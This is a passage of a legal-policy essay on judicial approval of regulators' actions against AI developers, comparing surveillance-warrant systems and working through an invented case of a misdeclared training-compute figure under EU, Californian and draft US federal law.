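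Under Britain's "double lock" for the intelligence agencies, a minister decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it. This would suit the suspension of a model quite well, because an elected politician would answer for how much danger the public should tolerate and the judge would check the evidence. But the commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, and so mainly asks whether the minister's conclusion was reasonable. A law on AI should let the judge decide plain facts for herself, such as how many chips a run used.

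Control over funding can also weaken independence. The commissioners work within the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), and the Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, sets its budget. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), its 2025/26 budget was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and the office had recently reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work.

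### What officials must prove

A prima facie case is evidence that would prove a claim if nobody contradicted it. Probable cause, the American standard for a criminal search, is a fair probability, which can be below 50%. The balance of probabilities requires the claim to be more likely true than false. The table shows roughly what evidence each standard would require in the running example, where a developer declared 40% utilisation when the real figure was 65%, and in a case about danger.

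| Standard | Falsified compute count | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie case | The model's size implies 1.6 times the declared total | One credible test in which the model did something dangerous |
| Probable cause | The same gap, plus an engineer's message doubting the 40% figure | Repeated results that a second evaluator has reproduced |
| Balance of probabilities | Chip logs that show 65% | Repeated results on the version customers use, which the developer has tried and failed to explain |

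A prima facie case is a poor test when the judge hears only one side, because nobody is there to contradict the regulator. That test works better for a short restriction after the developer has replied. Probable cause suits a surprise search, and a suspension of more than a few days should require proof on the balance of probabilities.

The law should also specify what officials have to prove. To prove an allegation of falsification, they have to show both that the figure was wrong and that somebody knew it was wrong, and chip logs can prove only the first. To get a search warrant, the regulator should only have to show that relevant records probably exist on the premises.

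Danger is harder to assess, because a judge can't sensibly apply a standard of proof to "dangerous" unless it is defined as a measurable claim. Suppose a law allows suspension if a model completes a specified attack on a simulated power grid in more than 10% of attempts, and evaluators report six successes in 20. If the true rate were only 10%, six or more successes would happen about 1% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the model is over the limit. Three or more would happen about a third of the time, so with three successes the judge should ask for further runs. Experts would still disagree about how closely the simulation resembles a real grid.

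### When the developer isn't in the room

A regulator may want to keep the application secret from the developer, or only some of the evidence. A surprise search requires keeping both secret. A suspension rarely requires a secret application, because the developer usually has to switch the model off itself. The judge can therefore hear the company by video within hours, unless someone there might copy the weights on learning of the application.

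A security-cleared advocate can challenge evidence that stays secret, but she needs instructions from the party she represents. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), about foreign terrorism suspects held without trial, the European Court of Human Rights required the government to disclose enough of the allegations for each detainee to instruct his advocate effectively. Similarly, a developer could learn, without seeing the prompts, that its model had written working attack code for a certain kind of hospital software.

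The FISA court must appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024, a year with 352 applications. These advisers assist the court and don't represent the target. A routine application built on false facts raises no new question of law, so the judge doesn't have to appoint anyone. One-sided applications against AI developers should be rare enough for the law to require an advocate in every case.

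The other substitute is a duty of candour, which obliges officials to tell the judge about evidence that weakens their case. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, failed in this duty during litigation over an informer known as Agent X, whose former partner accused him of abuse. MI5 told the courts that it had neither confirmed nor denied to a BBC journalist that Agent X worked for it, but an officer had confirmed it. Starmer (2025) told Parliament in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* that the High Court had concluded that MI5 misled the courts, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the special advocates.

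The advocates had security clearance, but MI5 gave them the same false account. MI5's lawyers had assumed that the staff who supplied the evidence understood their duty of candour and had not explained it to them, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). MI5 also misled IPCO. BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reported that a draft IPCO report had contradicted MI5's evidence, but the final version did not. The journalist knew the account was false because he had taken part in the conversation.

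An AI law could enforce candour by requiring a named official to certify that she had asked every evaluator for results that weakened the case for suspension, and to attach the raw data. Since *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), American courts have thrown out search warrants that depended on a deliberate or reckless falsehood, and a court should overturn a suspension on the same ground. No advocate can fully replace the developer, who knows what happened, so the suspension order should set the date of a full hearing without the developer having to apply for one.

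### Hours, not weeks

Some dangers require action before even an on-call judge can review an application drafted in advance. American and British surveillance law both let officials begin surveillance in an emergency before getting independent approval. The US attorney general must then apply to the FISA court within seven days. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must decide whether to approve the warrant by the end of the third working day after it is issued.

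Officials use these urgent exceptions more often than one might expect. In Britain, about one in seven warrants for targeted interception and hacking in 2024 were urgent (829 of 6,086), according to IPCO. Working days are also a poor way to set the approval deadline in an AI law. Commerce's letter to Anthropic arrived on a Friday evening, so a British-style deadline would have given the judge until the end of the following Wednesday.

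British food law has a procedure closer to what an AI regulator would need. An officer who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant by serving a notice. The notice lapses after three days unless the officer has applied to a magistrates' court, and the officer must warn the owner at least a day before applying. The closure also ends when the authority certifies that the owner has removed the risk. If the owner asks for a certificate, the authority must decide within 14 days.

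The weak point is that once the officer has applied, the closure lasts until the court decides, however long that takes. An order against a model should lapse 48 hours after the regulator serves it, weekends included, unless a judge has confirmed it. Orders against dangerous models would occasionally lapse because a judge was ill or the court was busy, so a second judge should be on call.

### Technical help for the judge

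The British commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel, which the 2016 Act requires. In 2024 it had six members from universities, government and industry, and the computer scientist Muffy Calder chaired it. Members also join inspections of the intelligence agencies and police, so they see how the techniques work in practice.

A court that hears AI cases could keep a similar list of a few engineers and publish their ties to developers and the regulator. An engineer who advises the court should do so in writing, and the developer should see the advice no later than the hearing after the order. Otherwise an unchallenged opinion could decide the case.

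Much of the help a judge needs is with knowing what to ask. According to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, James Boasberg, a federal judge who served on the FISA court, told a conference that judges ask agents how they know the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer. A judge in a case about an AI model might ask whether the evaluators tested the version that customers use or a copy without its filters. She might also ask how many failed attempts they left out of the application, and whether older models can do the same thing.

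### How long an order lasts, and who pays for a mistake

The judge can suspend a developer's activity until it meets a condition, such as adding a filter that blocks the reported technique, and set a final date in case the two sides never agree that it has done so. At renewal, the regulator should have to prove its case again with current evidence. Before a judicial commissioner renews a long undercover police operation, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report. This is better than rereading the original application, although commissioners refused none of the 102 renewals in 2024.

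Few legal systems require the government to pay for mistaken orders. American courts normally make a private company seeking an early injunction put up security for the other side's losses, but the federal rules exempt the government. English judges seldom ask a public authority to promise to cover such losses when it is enforcing the law, partly because the risk of having to pay might deter it from acting. English food law, however, requires the authority to compensate a restaurant for losses caused by a notice unless the officer applied to the court in time and the court is satisfied that the risk existed when he served it.

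Copying that rule for AI would be expensive. In the earlier example, a suspended model earns about $27 million a day, so a mistaken two-day order would cost about $55 million, more than twice IPCO's entire annual budget. If one order in ten were mistaken, the regulator would pay an average of about $5.5 million per order. A small regulator that had to cover this from its own budget would hardly ever act. The treasury should therefore pay, perhaps covering only refunds and direct costs if officials made an honest mistake, and lost profits too if they withheld evidence.

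### Whether judges approve nearly everything

Critics say that this machinery makes little difference because judges sign what they are given. The published figures look bad at first.

| Approver | Requests | Granted as proposed | Changed, partly refused or queried | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court, surveillance and searches, 2024 | 308 | 228 (74%) | 79 (26%) | 0 |
| FISA court, surveillance and searches, 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 97 (38%) | 3 (1%) |
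| UK judicial commissioners, 2024 | Over 7,200 | About 98% | 93 (1%) | 13 (0.2%) |
| Utah judges, search warrants, over three years | Over 33,000 | 93% | About 5% | About 2% |

The government must submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's administrators count these drafts, so their figures include changes that judges asked for at that stage. The U.S. Department of Justice also gives figures for final applications only. In 2025, judges modified eight of the 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. The share that judges changed is therefore 3% if only final applications count and 38% if drafts are included, for nearly the same cases. Neither figure measures how much the changes protected anyone, because a new reporting duty or a shorter order counts as a modification. The figures also leave out applications that the government improved on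 its own after a judge's questions.

A refusal rate has the same problem. If *w* is the share of applications that a judge ought to refuse, and *c* is the share of those she catches, then

refusal rate = w × c

The British refusal rate of 0.2% could mean that one application in 500 was bad and the commissioners caught every one, or that one in five was bad and they caught 1% of those. A strict judge may also have little to refuse, because officials who know she is strict will drop weak requests before she sees them.

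Reading time gives a better clue. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used timestamps from Utah's electronic warrant system and found that the median review took three minutes. Judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it. The state's judiciary disputes these findings, saying that the data contained errors and that judges spend about 12 minutes on average (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). A few long reviews could explain part of the gap, because they raise an average but barely move a median. Even 12 minutes would be far too short to review an application that rests on weeks of model testing.

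### What the auditors found

Auditors can estimate what judges miss by comparing approved applications with the evidence behind them. In 2019 the US Justice Department's Inspector General examined four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, each approved by a different judge. The Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions, and the department later conceded that the last two applications lacked probable cause.

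He then sampled 29 applications from other investigations. Since 2001, the FBI had required agents to keep a file documenting each fact in an application, but in 2021 he reported more than 400 failures to do so. The department reviewed the factual errors and judged only a handful to be material, so the audit doesn't show that judges approved many baseless wiretaps. But a judge can't notice that a fact lacks support if she never sees the file.

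British inspectors are more positive. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 and found good compliance overall. That is reassuring about routine warrants but less so about deception, because MI5 had misled the same office over Agent X.

A court could also measure *c* directly. With the judges' general consent, an auditor could slip in a few applications with planted flaws, much as airport security staff are tested with bags containing fake weapons. Since real AI applications would be rare, the court could run this test once a year.

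### A checklist for an approval step

These questions apply to both existing and draft schemes. The ones about contrary evidence and audits matter most, because independent judges approved the Page wiretaps without knowing what officials had left out.

1. Can the regulator, or a minister who wants the order, choose, pay or replace the approver?
2. Does the law name the fact that officials must prove, and use a stricter standard for a suspension than for a search?
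3. Can the approver decide disputed facts herself, or only ask whether the official was reasonable?
4. If the developer is absent, does somebody argue its side in every case, and does the order fix a date for a full hearing?
5. Does a named official certify that she looked for contrary evidence, and does a reckless falsehood void the order?
6. Does an emergency order lapse after a fixed number of hours, weekends included, even if the court is the one that is late?
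7. Can the approver consult an engineer without recent ties to either side, and does the developer eventually see the advice?
8. Does renewal require new evidence?
9. Does a developer get anything back after a mistaken order, and does the money come from outside the regulator's budget?
10. Does somebody publish the number of drafts that officials changed or withdrew as well as the refusals, and check a sample of approved applications against the original records?

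## One disputed compute declaration followed through every step

This case is invented. A developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and spent over $10 billion on AI in the past three years. It trained a model for 90 days on 20,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips), each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The developer told the European Commission that the run took 7.8 × 10^25 operations, and it published the same figure. It released the model 80 days after the run ended, without any of the documents that American laws require for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A former employee then told officials that the chips had run much faster than the company claimed.

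The case also assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as drafted and that its duties have taken effect. California's law and the federal bill are alternatives here, because the bill as introduced would bar states from enforcing most rules of this kind. That may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Trahan released a summary on 19 November of new text that would let more protective state laws survive, but nobody has published the text itself.

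### The arithmetic

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At full speed the cluster would have done

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

At 25% utilisation that comes to about 7.8 × 10^25, and at 40% to about 1.2 × 10^26. The run crosses the American threshold of 10^26 at about 32%. Erben and colleagues' usual range for language models, 20% to 60%, extends to both sides of that figure. If every value in the range were equally likely, there would be about a 70% chance that the run crossed the threshold. That probability is a good reason to ask questions but a poor basis for a penalty, because it is a guess about clusters in general.

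Even on the developer's figure, the run passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 within 12 days, and a utilisation of just over 3% would have been enough to pass it. The disputed number therefore doesn't affect the model's status in the EU, which is the only one of the three systems that makes the developer report that number. In the United States, whether the main duties apply depends on it.

Even if 25% is right, the developer is only about 2.2 × 10^25 operations short of the American threshold, or 26 more days on the same cluster at the same speed. California and the U.S. House of Representatives bill both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so officials should also ask what the developer did in the 80 days before release.

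A threshold based on cost would avoid the argument about utilisation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices. This run used 43.2 million chip-hours, so it would exceed that threshold at any price above about $2.31 per chip-hour, however busy the chips were. But the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes a model released two months ago.

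### Was the figure wrong, and was the mistake honest?

Both percentages could be true. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak while working, but breakdowns left the cluster idle for 34 of the 90 days, the average over the whole run was 25% and the developer's total was correct. Officials therefore need to know how many hours the chips worked and how fast they ran during those hours.

The job scheduler's logs give the hours. Training software usually records how many tokens it processes per second, which gives the speed. Suppose the model has 400 billion active parameters. By the 6 × P × D estimate, it processed about 32 trillion tokens if the developer is right and 52 trillion if the employee is. Checkpoints, the copies of the model that a developer saves during training, are a convenient check because their labels usually include the training step number. Multiplying the last step number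 by the tokens per step gives D.

The logs show that the chips ran on 88 of the 90 days at 40%, so the total was about 1.2 × 10^26. The true figure is about 60% above the declared one, but the Commission's guidelines allow only a 30% error.

A dated note written before the run shows that the developer took the 25% from an earlier, smaller model, which was a reasonable starting point. But from the second week a dashboard showed about 40%, and the manager who approved the figure received it every Monday. Nobody has found a message suggesting that she noticed, so this looks like a careless error. It would be a lie if someone had messaged staff to keep the 25% because the real number would put the company over the threshold.

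The European Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and ignoring a weekly dashboard is probably negligent. Neither California's penalty clause, as Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces it, nor the FRONTIER Act requires fault for a missing document, though the amount of California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation. An honest miscount could therefore lead to a penalty in the United States but not in the EU.

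The planning note also affects when the law began to apply. California's definition includes a developer that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's online copy of the act, *California SB 53* (2025). If the plan had assumed 40%, the law would have applied from the first day of training, even if breakdowns had later kept the total below the threshold. Because the plan assumed 25%, the developer can argue that the law applied only from about day 73, when the run passed 10^26.

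### From a polite question to a formal demand

The table shows who decides at each step and roughly how long it takes. The laws set few of these times, so most are guesses.

| Step | EU | California | FRONTIER Act as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | AI Office, alone; two weeks | Attorney General, alone; two weeks | Under Secretary for AI Security, alone; two weeks |
| Formal demand | Commission, alone; a month | Attorney General, with a court if the developer refuses; one to six months | No subpoena power, so the government has to sue first; several months |
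| Inspection or model access | Commission, alone; one to two months | Only through a lawsuit | Under Secretary can order an outside assessment; one to two months |
| Fine | Commission, with court review afterwards; a year, plus any court case | Court; a year or more | Court; a year or more |
| Suspected danger | Commission, alone; weeks to test, days to restrict | Attorney General could ask a court under general law; days, if a claim exists | Commerce Secretary, alone; hours to 45 days before a court can normally review it |

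The query should ask for the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed, their utilisation, and how the developer calculated that utilisation. It should also ask the developer to keep its records. None of the three laws penalises the developer for declining to answer at this stage. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to name a contact for such inquiries in their disclosure statements, but this developer hasn't filed a statement because it says the law doesn't cover it.

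If the developer doesn't answer, or its answer leaves out the logs, the European Commission can send an Article 91 request. The developer can object that the request is too vague, that it covers lawyers' advice, or that answering a question would amount to a confession. It can't gain time by sending a damaged archive, because under the Commission's procedural rules an unusable file counts as not received. The Commission has to tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to fix the file.

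In California, the developer's obvious objection to a subpoena is that it used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so the Attorney General has no authority to demand its records. That objection would probably fail. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to hand over payroll records for plants it said a federal labour law didn't cover. The Supreme Court held that the Labor Department could have the records to find out whether the law covered those plants. A California judge isn't bound to follow that reasoning in a state case, but would have little reason not to.

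The FRONTIER Act doesn't include a subpoena power. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the rules of civil procedure then require the developer to produce relevant documents. But the government has to accuse the company in public before it can get the records that would show whether the accusation is justified. The former employee's statement is probably enough to start a lawsuit here. Without it, officials would have only the 70% guess. Congress could let officials get the records before suing by giving the Under Secretary an ordinary subpoena power.

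### Inspection and model access

Neither would help much with this dispute. The run is over, and the model's weights don't record how many tokens it processed. If the Commission demanded the weights anyway, the developer could fairly argue that the request is disproportionate, because the Commission could answer the question from the logs at much less risk. In California, the Attorney General would have to sue and then ask to inspect the premises as part of the case, and the developer could oppose the request before a judge.

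Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order an ad hoc assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which has a right to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. But the power applies only to a "very large frontier developer", and a company becomes one only by training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore refuse the assessment by disputing the compute figure that the assessors might have checked, though it risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it turns out to be wrong.

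A bill could avoid the problem by letting the Under Secretary order a compute audit of any developer whose chips could have reached the threshold at, say, 60% utilisation. This run would have reached about 1.9 × 10^26 at that rate, so the audit could go ahead without agreement on the real figure.

### The fine

The developer corrects its figure and publishes the missing documents 60 days after release. The table gives the highest penalties for those 60 days.

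| Law | What counts | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of €20 billion | €600 million |
| California | Missing framework and missing transparency report, at $1 million each | $2 million |
| FRONTIER Act | One missing duty, at $1 million a day | $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Four missing duties: framework, transparency report, outside audit and licensed verifier | $240 million |
| FRONTIER Act | No disclosure statement, at $10,000 a day | $0.6 million |

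The length of the breach can affect the size of an EU fine but not the maximum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum itself depends on the length of the breach. It would exceed the EU maximum after 150 days if a court counted four duties and one euro were worth one dollar.

The EU figure is misleading for this case. The developer would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It would probably admit the arithmetic error but argue, with good reason, that the infringement was not grave, because it had notified the Commission of the model and the correct number would have led to the same duties. A fine near €600 million for a careless error that didn't affect the model's status would be hard to defend before the General Court, which can reduce it. The Commission would have a much better case for a large fine if the developer had repeated the 25% figure in reply to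 a formal request, after its staff had opened the logs.

The same error did more harm in the United States, where it kept the public from seeing the developer's risk assessments for 60 days. The developer can contest whether the run crossed 10^26, how many violations there were, and when its duties began. The FRONTIER Act gives a company 90 days to publish a framework after it first qualifies as a large developer. The developer would argue that the 90 days began on day 73 of the run, and the government would argue for day 1. Both deadlines fell before the model's release on day 170, so the later start date would not help the developer with the 60-day delay in publishing its risk assessments, but the earlier one would add 72 days to its breach of the framework requirement.

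Under the federal bill, a state Attorney General who opts in to receive the federal reports may sue for the federal penalty. By opting in, California's Attorney General could seek $60 million for a single missing document, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, and a lawsuit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put the state's on hold.

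### A late sign of danger

While the fine is still under discussion, a university team reports that the model can find flaws in the software that runs hospital drug pumps and write working code to exploit them. The team removed the safety filter first, and nobody has repeated the test. The compute error didn't cause this danger, but the evaluations the company skipped in the United States might have revealed it earlier.

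The Commission should now seek access to the model. It can use Article 92 to investigate a systemic risk without asking for documents first, and its decision can require access fast enough for the tests to run properly. The developer can contest the choice of experts and the depth of access, but the evaluation goes ahead in the meantime unless the court's president suspends it. If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can ask the developer under Article 93 to add safeguards or restrict the model.

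The developer has now conceded that it crossed 10^26, so the Under Secretary can order the ad hoc assessment under the FRONTIER Act. If the assessors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict only the model's work on software. The order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

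California has the weakest powers here. SB 53 doesn't let the state suspend a model, and a worrying test result isn't a "critical safety incident", so the developer doesn't have to report it as one. The Attorney General might ask a judge for an injunction under the state's general consumer or nuisance law, but would have to explain which law the model's abilities broke. The practical step is to tell federal officials, who could test the model themselves.

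### If the developer refuses to answer

Suppose the developer ignores the query and the formal demand. Its silence justifies more pressure to produce the records but not suspension, because silence isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer up to the same €600 million for the refusal itself, and the developer can challenge the fine afterwards. California's Attorney General would ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to sue, and a judge could penalise the developer for withholding evidence during the case.

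None of the three laws sets a presumed utilisation rate for a developer that withholds its logs, but a presumption like the one suggested earlier would suit this case well.

### If the logs are gone

The date of deletion matters most. Many companies delete old logs automatically, and none of the three laws expressly requires developers to keep raw chip logs. If these logs were deleted a month before the first query, the developer may have done nothing wrong. In that case, the regulator should estimate the total from cloud invoices, checkpoints and training data records, and accept a less precise figure.

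If someone deleted the logs the day after the query arrived, the case becomes one about hiding evidence. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant to seize backup drives and engineers' laptops before anyone wiped those too. This is the only variation in which a surprise search makes sense. The developer can object only afterwards, so the judge should limit the search to records of this run. In the civil case, a federal judge who found that the company meant to keep the logs from the other side could tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the company.

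The Commission has no power under the AI Act to raid an AI developer's offices. It can fine the company for an incomplete answer, draw its own conclusions from the remaining records, and ask national prosecutors whether the deletion broke a criminal law.

### If the danger is imminent

Now suppose criminals have already used the model against two hospitals. The regulator should restrict the model at once and leave the compute dispute for later. Ideally, the restriction would lapse after about two days unless a judge confirmed it, but neither the EU's rules nor the FRONTIER Act works that way.

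Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural regulation allows it to order interim measures "before opening proceedings". If it has already opened a fine case over the wrong figure, the developer can argue that it can no longer order them. The Commission would reply that the attacks concern a different breach, such as a failure to mitigate systemic risks, on which it hasn't opened proceedings. That is probably right, but an attack would be a bad time to argue the point. Officials could avoid the question by keeping the two matters in separate files from the start. They would also be wise not to rely on the compute error as the apparent breach, because a court would find it strange to take a model off the market over a number that made no difference to its legal status.

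The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order within hours and without notice, but only if the model's training compute is above 10^26 operations. If the attacks came before anyone had seen the logs, the Secretary would have to rely on the employee's statement and the invoices. A developer that sincerely believed the 25% figure could dispute the order at a hearing inside the department, but might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to check the compute calculation. Congress could remove the problem by letting an emergency order cover any model that shows the danger, whatever its compute.

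### If the minister has attacked the company

Finally, suppose that the Commerce Secretary called the developer a national disgrace on television a month before the first query. The Secretary's opinion of the company doesn't change the evidence in the logs, so the dispute about utilisation can go on as before, preferably with an outside engineer doing the calculation. Any penalty under the FRONTIER Act would already need a court.

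Suspension is the most worrying step because the Secretary would both make the decision and choose the hearing officer. Unless an attack is under way, the Secretary should have to convince a judge before the order takes effect, but the bill doesn't provide for that. The order must include a compliance date, and a Secretary who wanted to show good faith could set a later one and appoint a retired judge to hold the hearing. A Secretary who wanted revenge would set an early date and choose a less independent hearing officer.

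California's Attorney General is an elected politician and may also have attacked the company, but has to prove the case to a court before the developer pays anything. That hostility could still lead to a burdensome subpoena, which a judge can narrow.

The EU offers limited protection here. In *Volkswagen* (2000), the EU's lower court criticised the Commission for letting the press learn of a planned fine before adopting the decision. The court refused to annul the decision on that ground, because nothing showed that the outcome would otherwise have been different. A developer insulted by a commissioner would face the same difficulty, and would do better to challenge the reasoning and the amount of the fine, which the court can examine in full.
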